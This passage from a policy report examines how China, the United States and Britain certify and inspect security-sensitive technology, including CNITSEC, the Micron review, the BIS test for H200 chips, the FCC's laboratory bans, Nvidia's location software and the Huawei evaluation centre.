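A second body, the China Cybersecurity Review, Certification and Market Regulation Big Data Center, belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation, a civilian regulator. A table published by Mondaq, which uses what appears to be the center's earlier name (China Cybersecurity Review Technology and Certification Center), lists its certification schemes for mobile apps, data security management and, since 2018, critical network equipment and specialised security products. The center also does much of the practical work when the government reviews a purchase on national security grounds.

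China's Certification and Accreditation Administration decides which bodies may certify, and the China National Accreditation Service (CNAS) checks the competence of laboratories and certification bodies. Both operate under the same market regulator as the Big Data Center, which weakens their claim to independence from it. American practice is somewhat similar, since NIST, another government agency, accredits the laboratories that work for the American scheme.

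China has a separate regulator for cryptography, the State Cryptography Administration. Chinese law calls cryptography "commercial" if it protects information that is not a state secret, and approved bodies certify products that contain it. Certification is voluntary for many of these products but compulsory for some that affect national security or the public interest. The tests cover Chinese algorithms such as SM2 for digital signatures and SM4 for encryption. If China applied this scheme to a location check, an American vendor would probably have to build SM2 into the part of the chip that signs the replies. Washington would then have to decide whether to trust a Chinese signature method, as Beijing would with an American one. Rolf expects this division to last, with China or Russia wanting "a whole other set of algorithms" and industry having to satisfy both.

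### The "secure and reliable" lists

DIGITIMES reported that CNITSEC issued a notice on 26 December 2023 with the first results of a programme that assesses whether processors, operating systems and databases are "secure and reliable". Government bodies consult the results when they buy computers, so a listing is very valuable to vendors.

The first list had 18 processors, all from companies in China, including Huawei, Phytium and Loongson. It had none from Intel or AMD, the American firms whose processors run most of the world's personal computers and servers. But it did include chips from Zhaoxin and Hygon that use the x86 instruction set, which Intel created, and Hygon had licensed its early designs from AMD. These cases suggest that the assessors cared less about where a design originated than about who now controls it.

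CNITSEC examines a product's core technology, its security, and its developer's capacity to keep developing and supplying it. A foreign vendor might meet the security requirement by submitting its chip to a thorough laboratory, but no laboratory can guarantee that the US government will not cut off supplies. An American company subject to export controls is therefore at a serious disadvantage.

That first list covered general-purpose processors rather than AI accelerators, so it did not apply to Nvidia's AI chips. In December 2025, however, press reports said that Beijing had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to a separate list of approved suppliers for public bodies. A foreign AI chip could still be excluded from much of the public sector even with an excellent evaluation report.

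### What a foreign vendor submits and what it gets back

A vendor selling in China may face several procedures, depending on the product and the buyer. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), equipment in the official catalogue of critical network equipment and specialised security products must pass certification or testing before it can be sold. The guide adds that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, must go through a national security review if a purchase may affect national security.

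| Procedure | Who applies, and to whom | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of catalogued equipment | Vendor, to an approved certifier or laboratory | Samples and technical documents | Certificate or test result that permits sale |
| Evaluation under GB/T 18336 | Vendor, to CNITSEC | Security claims and design documents; source code at higher levels | Certificate at an assurance level |
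| Commercial cryptography | Vendor, to an approved certifier | Samples and a description of the cryptography | Certificate |
| "Secure and reliable" assessment | Developer, to CNITSEC | Evidence on technology, security and continued supply | Place on a public list, or nothing |
| Cybersecurity review | Chinese buyer, to the review office | Application, analysis of the risk and purchase documents | Decision addressed to the buyer |

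China's cybersecurity review differs most from a Common Criteria evaluation. Its current rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络安全审查办法* (2021) (Cybersecurity Review Measures), took effect in February 2022. Thirteen government bodies, including the Ministry of State Security and the State Cryptography Administration, issued them jointly. The review office is part of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

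The Chinese buyer must judge in advance whether a purchase might harm national security and, if so, apply for a review. It must also make the vendor promise to cooperate with any review, not to use its position to obtain user data illegally or take control of users' equipment, and not to interrupt supplies or technical support without good reason. The last promise is awkward for an American company, since an export ban would force it to choose between Chinese and American law.

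The office then considers the effect on national security, including the risk that political or trade disputes will interrupt supply. Difficult cases go to a special procedure that should normally take up to 90 working days but can last longer. The rules do not guarantee the vendor a technical report that it could use to correct a fault or contest a finding. According to Recorded Future, Wang Jun, chief engineer of CNITSEC, told a Chinese newspaper in June 2017 that the government had certified his centre to carry out such reviews. He later described the reviewers as professional "third parties". CNITSEC may therefore examine a vendor's product even if the vendor never applied there.

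Microsoft's experience in China is the longest record of what a vendor can gain by disclosing its source code. As Kozy recounts, Microsoft gave CNITSEC access to its source code in 2003 under an agreement meant to reassure the Chinese government about using its software, and renewed the arrangement in 2010. Chinese security companies also received access. Microsoft later created a special Chinese edition of Windows 10 in a joint venture with a Chinese state company, but in 2017 Wang was still discussing the need to suspend government use of it until it was "secure and controllable". Access to the code evidently did not settle the objections to Microsoft's software, perhaps because they were never only about the code.

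### The Micron review

The most important test of the review system so far began on 31 March 2023, when the CAC announced a review of products sold in China by Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. The rules let member bodies of the review system start a case without a buyer's application if the Communist Party's top cyberspace commission approves. On 21 May, the CAC said that Micron's products had "relatively serious" cybersecurity problems and posed a major risk to critical infrastructure. It told operators of such infrastructure to stop buying them.

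The CAC did not say which products had problems or describe any flaw that others could test. The US Commerce Department said the restrictions had no basis in fact. Micron estimated that about half of its revenue from customers headquartered in China was at risk, a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In 2025 it reportedly decided to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

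Many observers saw the CAC's penalty against Micron as retaliation. Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and in December it had blacklisted YMTC, a Chinese memory maker that competes with Micron. Chinese buyers could also turn to South Korean and domestic suppliers, so the penalty hurt Micron more than it hurt them. The timing fits this explanation well, but it is circumstantial evidence. The CAC could have found a real flaw and kept it secret, or its reviewers might have worried mainly about a future interruption in supply, which their rules allow them to consider. The announcement was too vague for outsiders to tell which explanation was right.

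Ma, a Chinese legal scholar, warned of this danger years earlier in *国家网络安全审查制度的保障功能及其实现路径* (on the protective function of the review system), written while the Cybersecurity Law was still a draft. He argued that treating reviews as countermeasures against other states would not solve China's security problems and would reduce the system to a policy tool. He wanted clearer standards that both reviewers and suppliers could follow. His argument applies to the Micron review whatever its true motive, because outsiders cannot tell whether the office had good reasons if it gives none they can test. Any vendor that now receives a bad result from the same office can easily claim that the decision was political.

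### Can an agency linked to intelligence be a neutral evaluator?

American critics argue that CNITSEC has a conflict of interest. An evaluator finds flaws so that vendors can fix them, but an intelligence service may want to exploit them. Recorded Future warned that foreign companies would have to choose between giving their technology to the MSS and losing the Chinese market. Because a company usually sells much the same product everywhere, a flaw the ministry found in Beijing could also endanger customers in Europe or America.

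The strongest evidence concerns the vulnerability database, CNNVD. Kozy cites a 2017 analysis that found CNITSEC and CNNVD had probably delayed reports of certain flaws to leave time for attacks. In one later case, a hacking group known to work for the MSS used a flaw in Microsoft's software, CVE-2018-0802, a month before the public learned that the Chinese firm Qihoo 360 had discovered it. Recorded Future (2017) found that a Guangdong evaluation centre under CNITSEC had worked since 2014 on a joint laboratory with Boyusec, a contractor it linked to the hacking group APT3.

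This evidence supports the suspicion of a conflict of interest but does not prove that CNITSEC has misused a vendor's confidential documents. The delays concerned flaws that researchers had reported to a database, and Qihoo 360 did not need Microsoft's source code from CNITSEC to find one. Kozy says only that the centre was "likely" passing on valuable flaws as early as 2003, and Recorded Future writes of what the ministry could "possibly" do. Both sources come from the American security industry, which has its own interests. A vendor would still be unwise to wait for proof, because a successful theft of this kind would leave few traces.

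CNITSEC's defenders can reply that Western governments do much the same. On the Chinese version of its website, CNITSEC points out that the United States, Britain, Germany, France and other states set up their own national evaluation systems. The American scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), lists the Department of Defense as its address, and Rolf retired from the NSA when he left NIAP. Canada's scheme belongs to its signals intelligence agency. Spain's certification body is part of the National Cryptologic Centre, which sits within the Spanish intelligence service. Given the NSA's role in Dual_EC_DRBG, Beijing has at least as concrete a reason to distrust NIAP as Washington has to distrust CNITSEC.

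Recorded Future likens the MSS's control of the Chinese database to a hypothetical in which the CIA ran the American one, and distinguishes this from what the NSA did. The NSA kept flaws in Microsoft's software to itself for use in its hacking tools, but it did not control the public database and could not suppress other people's reports there. The distinction is fair for databases, but it does not help much with product evaluation, where the NSA's position is fairly similar to the one the MSS reportedly holds in China.

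Most Western schemes rely on private laboratories, so several people outside the agency know what the tests found. An order to conceal a flaw would have to cover all of them, or it would bind only the agency's own staff. In China, CNITSEC both evaluates and certifies products, and it also runs the vulnerability database. Members of the CCRA inspect one another's schemes, though the inspectors usually come from friendly states. A vendor can avoid intelligence agencies altogether by applying in the Netherlands, where a private company, TrustCB, runs the scheme, or in Japan, where an agency for promoting information technology runs it.

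Chinese vendors have used this freedom. The private firm atsec lists in its *Common Criteria* a 2026 certificate for Huawei's MA5800, a piece of network equipment that passed at assurance level 3 with additions under the European Union's new certification scheme. Atsec also has a laboratory in Beijing, which was accredited for security testing in December 2025 under an industry programme for login devices, according to FIDO Alliance's *atsec (Beijing) Information Technology Co., Ltd. (atsec China)*. Political rivalry evidently does not always prevent ordinary commercial certification. However, buyers of certified products want to know whether a product resists criminals, and they seldom ask whether two rival governments could both rely on it.

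Trust in NIAP (United States) or CNITSEC (China), as in any laboratory under state direction, should depend on whether its own government would gain from a false certificate. The claim that no state agency can be neutral is too broad, since it would disqualify both.

### What a certificate would prove to the other side

Suppose China and the United States sign a treaty limiting how much computing power each may use to train AI models. Huawei adds a usage monitor to its chips, and CNITSEC certifies that the monitor reports accurately. If the United States also received the written requirements, it would know that the monitor met them. It could also expect fewer accidental faults. But it would learn little from the certificate about deliberate faults, because the Chinese government itself might want to falsify the reports.

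CNITSEC would be more convincing about Nvidia's chips, since it has no reason to protect an American backdoor. If it examined one in depth and found no remote shutdown function, China would gain some of the assurance it wants as host, and Washington could use the result to answer Chinese objections. But the examination would let a centre with reported ties to the MSS study the location check.

An American certificate has the opposite limits. If NIAP certified Nvidia's location check, the United States could use the result for its own enforcement. At NIAP's usual evaluation levels, though, the United States would still need separate tests against a stronger attacker. China would learn almost nothing about hidden functions, and the certificate would come from a scheme run by the NSA. A NIAP certificate for a Huawei chip could be more persuasive, but Huawei would have to give its designs to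 an American intelligence agency.

China's demand for continued supply is harder still to meet. Even if both sides trusted every test of an Nvidia chip, the United States could withhold replacement chips, software updates and technical support, and China would have reason to call the chip unreliable.

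## Rules that accept only one side's laboratories

When states do not recognise each other's certificates, one of them can take the simpler course of accepting only laboratories within its reach. The United States has done this twice since 2025, for AI chips that American companies sell to China and for the phones, cameras and other radio devices that Americans buy. These rules suit the US government but offer the other side almost nothing.

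### The laboratory test for H200-class chips

On 15 January 2026 the United States eased its policy on selling certain AI chips to China and Macau. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse an export licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now decide applications case by case, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. The change applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

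Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure from American export law. In simplified form,

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × length in bits of the numbers processed

and if a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The MI325X, made by its American competitor AMD, reaches about 20,900 and only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not.

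Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the exporter's description. BIS accepts a laboratory only if it is headquartered in the United States and does the testing there. No company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo may control the laboratory. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain from the sale except through its fee.

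That fee presumably comes from the exporter, who chooses the laboratory, receives its certificate and passes it on to BIS. The laboratory therefore remains under the usual commercial pressure. BIS's main protection is the power to disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses the case-by-case policy until it names another. The rule does not mention accreditation and requires only that the laboratory have the expertise to check the exporter's figures.

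The laboratory may test a representative sample instead of every chip. It chooses the sample itself, so the exporter cannot set aside a few suitable chips for testing. BIS does not say how large the sample must be. If 5% of the chips in a large batch were a more powerful model in disguise, a random sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

The laboratory must confirm that four figures are no higher than the application states: the TPP, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips and equipment, and the amount of memory in the same package. The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption and explain any change to the specifications since launch, but BIS does not list power consumption among the figures the laboratory must check.

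The United States can use these figures to check whether China is getting more computing power than the licence allows. But running calculations on a chip shows only that it can go at least that fast, and it might go faster if somebody removed a limit in its firmware. This hardly matters for the H200, which is an ordinary commercial product, but it would matter for a chip that the vendor had slowed down for the Chinese market.

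The rule gives China, as the host, none of the assurance it needs. The test does not show whether the chip contains anything else, so an H200 with a hidden shutdown command would still have the right four figures and pass. The rule refers more broadly to the chip's "technical capabilities and functions", but the laboratory only compares the chip with the exporter's description, and an exporter that had hidden a function would be unlikely to describe it. The rule also gives China no say in the choice of laboratory, no right to watch the tests and no copy of the certificate.

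The test might even make China more suspicious. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, but the easier policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments from anywhere else, so an H200 has to pass through the United States instead of going directly from Taiwan to Shanghai. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described NSA staff intercepting network equipment bound for foreign customers and installing surveillance implants. Nothing suggests that anyone has done this to an H200. But a Chinese buyer cannot see what happens to the chips between the factory and the port, and an American certificate of their speed would not show whether anyone had tampered with them.

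Several of the remaining conditions have little to do with how the chips could be misused. The exporter must show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer or use up factory capacity needed for their orders. The total TPP of the chips sent to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same model that the exporter has shipped to American customers. Sending the chips through the United States also raises revenue, because chips of this class face a 25% tariff when they enter the country on their way to foreign buyers. President Trump announced the tariff the day before the rule took effect.

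Other conditions do concern security, but they require a good deal of the host. The Chinese customer must describe how it screens the companies that rent its chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places. These disclosures would show BIS who uses the chips without giving the users any new information about the chips.

### The FCC's ban on laboratories that a foreign adversary controls

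The FCC's laboratory rules apply to far more products, but the tests are much simpler. An FCC-recognised laboratory measures a device's radio emissions, and a private certification body reviews the report and grants approval. Certification bodies must be in the United States or a country that has a mutual recognition agreement with it. In May 2025, 23 of the 39 certification bodies were in the United States. According to an FCC press release (2026), laboratories once faced the same restriction. From 2015 the FCC also accepted laboratories in countries without such an agreement, and it went on to recognise hundreds there.

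In May 2025 the FCC barred any laboratory that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. The term covers companies on several American blacklists and every government the Commerce Department has designated a foreign adversary, including China's. The idea had support from both parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025) traces the original proposal to Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democrat who chaired the FCC before Brendan Carr, a Republican.

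The FCC defines control broadly. A laboratory fails the test if a prohibited entity holds 10% or more of its shares or votes, or has the power to decide important matters for it, even if the entity never uses that power. A laboratory also fails if it acts on such an entity's orders, gets most of its money from one, or belongs to a government hierarchy. To make the test workable, the FCC requires laboratories to report every owner with 5% or more.

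One example is CTTL, a Beijing laboratory that the FCC had recognised and whose tests had contributed to thousands of approvals since 2007. CTTL is a department of CAICT, a research academy that belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to the FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), the agency notified CTTL in September 2025, considered two written replies and withdrew recognition the following February.

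CTTL objected that the FCC was acting for political reasons and had no evidence of poor work. It said that its testing had never led to a security incident or a breach of a client's trust, and that a state-owned laboratory following the international standard for test laboratories posed no threat. The FCC did not dispute any of this. Only the Chinese state's ownership of the laboratory mattered under the rule, and CTTL had admitted it.

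CTTL was right that the FCC had found no fault with its tests, but a good record is weak evidence of what a state-owned laboratory would do under orders. CTTL also looks less independent than its defence implied. Its first reply described its ownership in terms that apparently belonged to a different laboratory, the Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and the two laboratories defended themselves in very similar words. They may simply have shared a draft, since both have ties to CAICT.

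Laboratories with mixed ownership are harder to judge. Seven laboratories lost recognition in the first round, in September 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reports that one of them claimed a German firm actually controlled it. The FCC's later list of excluded laboratories includes TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo) and UL-CCIC, whose names suggest joint ventures with a German and an American testing company. Because the limit is 10%, having a Western majority owner does not prevent such a laboratory's exclusion. The limit lets the FCC avoid long arguments about who really runs a laboratory, but it may exclude some that a Western company manages.

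The FCC gives inconsistent figures for how many laboratories it has excluded. Its April 2026 order counts 23 that it no longer recognises, including some whose recognition expired or whose applications it denied, but later says that the FCC has "ceased to recognize 21 labs" in recent months. The two figures may cover different periods or use different definitions, but the order does not explain the difference. The footnote naming the 23 lists KSIGN (Guangdong) Testing twice, so it contains only 22 different names. By October, the number was several dozen, according to *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

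### From ownership to location

In April 2026 the FCC proposed to go further and withdraw recognition from every laboratory in a country that has neither a mutual recognition agreement nor a comparable trade agreement with the United States. A private laboratory in Shenzhen with no link to the Chinese state would lose recognition along with CTTL.

One reason the FCC gave was that it can compel a laboratory in the United States to answer its questions quickly but has trouble doing so abroad. It complained that companies in countries without reciprocal agreements have used the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering legal documents across borders, to escape responsibility for repeated violations. The FCC also wanted other countries to treat American laboratories as well as it treated theirs.

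Another worry was theft, because laboratories see confidential details of new products, often months before they go on sale. As an example, the FCC cites a book about Apple, according to which Chinese competitors imitated the iPhone X and its face recognition surprisingly quickly. But the quoted passage contains no claim that a test laboratory was responsible. A competitor could also look for the design in the Chinese factories that assemble many of these devices.

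A fourth concern was the concentration of testing in China. In 2024, American laboratories tested 3.6% of newly approved devices and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5%, which leaves about 84% for the rest of the world. In October 2025, Broadband Breakfast reported that the FCC estimated China's share alone at about 75%. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) puts it at more than 82% for 2025. Better data may explain part of the increase, but at either figure, excluding Chinese laboratories overnight would have stopped most new devices from reaching American shops.

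In 2025, when the FCC first raised the idea of excluding all laboratories in China, technology and telecommunications trade groups objected that it would needlessly reduce the world's testing capacity. Some American testing companies were more supportive. RF Safety Laboratory suggested refusing laboratories from any country that insists on local testing for its own market. CKC Certification Services proposed offering China a reciprocal agreement first and imposing restrictions only if it refused. These companies know the business well, but they also stand to gain customers if Chinese laboratories are excluded.

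The FCC considered milder measures, such as a fee of perhaps $20,000 for each application that relied on a laboratory in a country without an agreement, or extra checks on products already on sale. Either would have made Chinese laboratories less attractive without excluding them. Extra checks would also have addressed the accuracy of the results directly, because another laboratory can repeat radio emission measurements at modest cost.

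The commissioners chose the ban, unanimously adopting a final rule on 29 October 2026 that takes effect on 1 December 2028. According to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026), the delay is meant to let manufacturers find new laboratories and let those laboratories expand. Capacity may shrink sooner, because recognition lasts for at most two years and many Chinese laboratories may not bother to renew it. Approvals granted before the deadline remain valid.

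Steptoe's *FCC Adopts Geographic Limits on Equipment Testing, Bans Chinese Labs* (2026) explains that test setup, measurement, analysis and report preparation must all take place in an approved country. A laboratory therefore cannot comply by opening an office in Singapore and continuing to test in Shenzhen. Manufacturers may still have prototypes tested in China during development, as long as they do not use the results in their application. This exception is sensible for industry, but it weakens the argument about theft, because a Chinese laboratory may see the product even earlier than before.

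The list of approved "reciprocal economies" includes Taiwan, Vietnam, Malaysia and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department's definition of China as a foreign adversary also covers Hong Kong, so the FCC would reject a laboratory owned by the Hong Kong government but could accept a private one there. In the October draft of the rule, the FCC declined for the time being to exclude laboratories for having owners from a country without an agreement. According to Legal 500's *FCC To Vote On Limiting Equipment Authorization Testing To The US* (2026), this was because the FCC was mainly concerned with physical jurisdiction. A private Chinese testing company could therefore move its work to Malaysia, although the FCC is now asking for comments on closing that route too.

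An agreement on reciprocal treatment does not by itself give the FCC power over a foreign laboratory. The passage the FCC quotes from the American trade agreement with Malaysia, for example, obliges Malaysia to treat American laboratories no worse than its own. That helps American laboratories do business there, but it does not oblige a Malaysian laboratory to answer questions from the American government. The FCC argues more plausibly that such agreements let it learn how well a partner supervises its laboratories.

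| Test | H200 rule (January 2026) | FCC rule on control (2025) | FCC rule on location (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No control from China, Macau or another embargoed country; no stake in any party to the sale | No prohibited entity may own 10% or more, or have power over important decisions | No new test, but the FCC is asking whether to add one |
| Location | Headquarters and testing in the United States | No restriction | Testing in the United States or a reciprocal economy |
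| Legal reach | Full, since the laboratory works on American soil | Often weak, since private laboratories in China could continue | Full in the United States; elsewhere it depends on the partner government |
| Removal of a laboratory | At any time and for any reason | After written notice and at least 30 days to reply | Recognition of laboratories in other countries ends on 1 December 2028 |

The BIS rule is stricter than the FCC's, but in a sense it protects less. BIS allows only American laboratories to check four performance figures, and it can dismiss any laboratory without giving a reason. The FCC accepts laboratories in dozens of countries and gives them a chance to reply. BIS can be strict because it deals with a few chip models from a few American companies, whereas the FCC has to keep an entire consumer market supplied.

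Rivals could easily copy either rule. If China adopted the FCC's definition of control and put the United States on its list, it would exclude any laboratory over which American officials had power in important matters, even if they never used that power. BIS arguably has such power over H200 laboratories, because it can disqualify them for any reason. China would then have to reject those laboratories because of the same power that leads the United States to trust them.

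### China summons Nvidia

The dispute over hidden functions in Nvidia's chips began before the H200 rule. On 31 July 2025 the CAC, the regulator that had reviewed Micron, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier American limits. About two weeks before the summons, the American government had said it would let sales resume.

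As in the Micron case, the CAC's announcement described no flaw that anyone could test. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Congress was indeed already considering the Chip Security Act, but a proposal to add tracking to future chips is not evidence that the H20 had it. If anything, it suggests that American legislators believed existing chips lacked it.

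Nvidia immediately denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement that addressed Washington as much as Beijing. He argued that chips should never have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers would eventually find them. He also rejected a comparison with the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. He argued that those are optional software that the owner controls, whereas someone else would control a kill switch in the hardware.

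The statement was a sensible answer, but it could not settle the matter, since a company under a secret order from its government would publish the same denial. The later H200 rule would not have helped either, because its laboratories do not look for backdoors. At the time of the summons, there was no arrangement for an evaluator acceptable to both governments to examine the chip and report its findings.

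### Approvals and sales of the H200

Beijing has been slow to approve purchases of the H200. In late January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, to buy a first batch. The approvals did not lead to steady trade. Nvidia's shipments are halted and sales appear to have stopped for now, although the American rule that allows them is still in force.

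Concern about security and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers could both explain this, but Beijing would act somewhat differently under each motive. If it worried mainly about hidden functions, it would probably bar the chips first from government offices and critical infrastructure, ask for an examination, and relax the ban if the chips passed. If it wanted mainly to build up its own industry, it would restrict foreign chips only where Chinese ones were good enough to replace them.

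The reported pattern, including the official push for domestic processors, fits the second explanation better. The companies that reportedly received the first approvals are among those that most need powerful chips, and no published technical finding about the H200 accompanied the restrictions. The July 2025 summons is better evidence of a security motive, because the CAC asked about a specific risk and demanded documents. But the summons came just as the H20 was about to return to the market and compete with Chinese products.

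Security and protectionist motives also overlap. China counts a possible American export ban as a security risk, so purchases it makes for security can look exactly like protectionism.

American policy mixes security and commercial motives just as much. Carr told an interviewer in 2025 that it "wouldn't be a bad thing" if excluding Chinese laboratories led to more testing in the United States, and the H200 rule reserves supplies for American customers. So when one government says it distrusts the other's laboratories or products, the other can reply, often correctly, that money is also a motive.

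### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, between the summons and the H200 rule, it emerged that Nvidia had built its delay-based location check as software. Nvidia presented it as an optional service to help owners of large data centres monitor their equipment. Customers would install it themselves, it would only read data from the chips, and Nvidia planned to publish the source code of the part that customers run.

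This design does more to address the host's concerns than a function hidden in the hardware would, because an operator can read the published code, watch what it sends and remove it. But the code relies on firmware and keys, and publishing the code does not open those to inspection. A Chinese expert could establish that the software contained no shutdown command and still know nothing about the firmware and keys.

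Nvidia later decided to make the software compulsory for some foreign cloud providers, which undermines Reber's distinction between a feature the owner controls and one that someone else controls. Those providers can still inspect the software, but they cannot remove it and remain in good standing with Nvidia. The verifying state also has no independent check. Nvidia writes the software, runs the servers and sells the chips, so the American government has to trust a company that loses a customer whenever it reports a diversion.

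### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced AI chips before export. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. Cotton's text gives the Commerce Department 180 days after the law takes effect to impose the requirement. A company with an export licence would have to inform BIS if it learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that somebody had tampered with it. Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments would study whether chips needed further security mechanisms, which Commerce could later require.

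Congressional leaders have cleared the Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, but it will become law only if both chambers pass that bill and the president signs it. Negotiators may also have changed details of the original text.

As introduced, the Act specifies what the mechanisms should do in much more detail than who should examine them. Vendors would build the location check, exporters would report problems, and the Commerce Department could verify where chips are in any way it considered appropriate. The Act does not require an independent laboratory to attack the mechanism before it goes into use. If Congress passed it in this form, an exporter would need an outside laboratory to confirm the speed of an H200 bound for China, but not to confirm that the chip's location check worked.

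The Commerce Department could partly fill this gap by adding the location check to the duties of the laboratories in the H200 rule. The laboratories would need different skills, because extracting a key from a chip is not routine work like measuring memory bandwidth. Testing a sample from every shipment makes sense for performance, but a serious attempt to defeat a security mechanism takes months and has to be made once for each design and again after important changes. Even then, the laboratories would be testing on behalf of the United States alone.

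Supporters of the Act argue that smugglers are moving large numbers of chips to China through other countries, and that BIS has too few officials to visit the data centres where the chips are supposed to be. With a location check, officials would know where to look. Supporters add that many chips already have the necessary functions, so vendors could introduce a check quickly and cheaply, and that Washington might allow more exports if it could see where the chips went. Nvidia was reluctant to have Congress require such a check, but it has built software that does roughly the same thing, which strengthens the technical part of this argument.

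The chip industry's main objection is that compulsory tracking would drive foreign customers to other suppliers. The CAC's summons gave the industry a good example, because a bill that had not passed gave Beijing a public reason to question Nvidia. Companies also dislike having the government prescribe a design, and 180 days is short for hardware that takes years to develop. The time limit is less of a problem if the check can run as software on existing chips.

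Security critics worry that a compulsory mechanism creates a weakness in every chip that carries it. Reber compared such mechanisms to the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The NSA designed it, and the government would have kept copies of the keys so that police with a warrant could listen in. The comparison is not entirely fair to the Chip Security Act, since a location check does not give anyone access to a customer's data. But the Act's study of further mechanisms could lead to more intrusive ones, so critics have reason to ask where the requirements would stop.

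The Clipper chip's encryption method was secret, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it, who reported finding no significant risk. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered a flaw in another part of the system. Each call carried a block of data that the police needed to find the right key, and only a 16-bit checksum protected it. By trying about 65,000 (2¹⁶) possibilities, a user could produce a false block that the chip would accept, and so keep the encryption while locking out the police. The government had chosen the five reviewers and asked them about the strength of the encryption, which mattered to users, but the flaw Blaze found harmed the government itself.

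## Supervised inspection of a rival's product

A state that distrusts foreign evaluators can ask to examine a product itself, on terms that the vendor accepts. Britain did this with Huawei for more than a decade and published the results every year from 2015 to 2021. Huawei became prominent in British telecommunications in 2004, when it won a contract to help upgrade BT's network. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where British staff would look for weaknesses in its products. Britain was in the position of a host state, with the equipment in its networks, and wanted to know that a rival's supplier had not left a way to spy on them or shut them down.

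### Huawei's employees with British clearances

Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed the staff. But GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, sponsored their security clearances, at the level members of the intelligence services need. Only British nationals could apply. The first managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). In 2017 and 2018, four recruits who had already started work failed the vetting and had to leave.

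In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that Huawei's own employees could evaluate its products independently, and recommended that GCHQ employ the evaluators instead. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, disagreed in his review for the UK Government, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He conceded that having Huawei employ the evaluators seemed to create conflicts of interest, but thought it the best way to keep full access to Huawei's equipment, code and engineers. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it hard to show everything to outsiders. Taxpayers might also have become liable for losses if GCHQ had come between Huawei and its customers. Darroch recommended that GCHQ take the lead in appointing the centre's senior staff and that a new board oversee the centre.

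The HCSEC Oversight Board first met in 2014, chaired by the head of GCHQ's cyber security work. A Huawei executive was his deputy, and the other members were from Huawei, government departments and the network operators BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed. The government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering in the centre's work. The first audit found that Huawei's British management had been setting the inspectors' bonuses without consulting the centre's managers. The board rated this a low risk and had the centre's managers review future bonuses.

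The inspectors received source code and equipment, and often the settings operators used in their networks. They tested single products in isolation (product evaluations) and recreated parts of operators' networks to attack them (solution evaluations). In 2018 they moved to a larger building that British security teams judged secure and Huawei accredited to hold all its source code.

Huawei took a considerable risk in agreeing to this. In 2014, newspapers published leaked documents describing how the NSA, GCHQ's closest partner, had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to learn how to exploit its equipment. Huawei was nevertheless paying GCHQ-vetted reviewers to search its code for flaws, presumably to keep its British customers.

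### From source code to running software

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, which a machine can run. Huawei compiled its software in China and sent the binaries to British operators, while the inspectors in Banbury read the source code. A backdoor added during compilation would have been in the network but not in the code the inspectors read.

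Inspectors can close this gap by compiling the vendor's source code themselves, with the same tools and settings, and comparing the result with the binary the vendor shipped. A build is reproducible if everyone who does this gets exactly the same file. Inspectors then only have to check that the digests of the two files match, which takes seconds.

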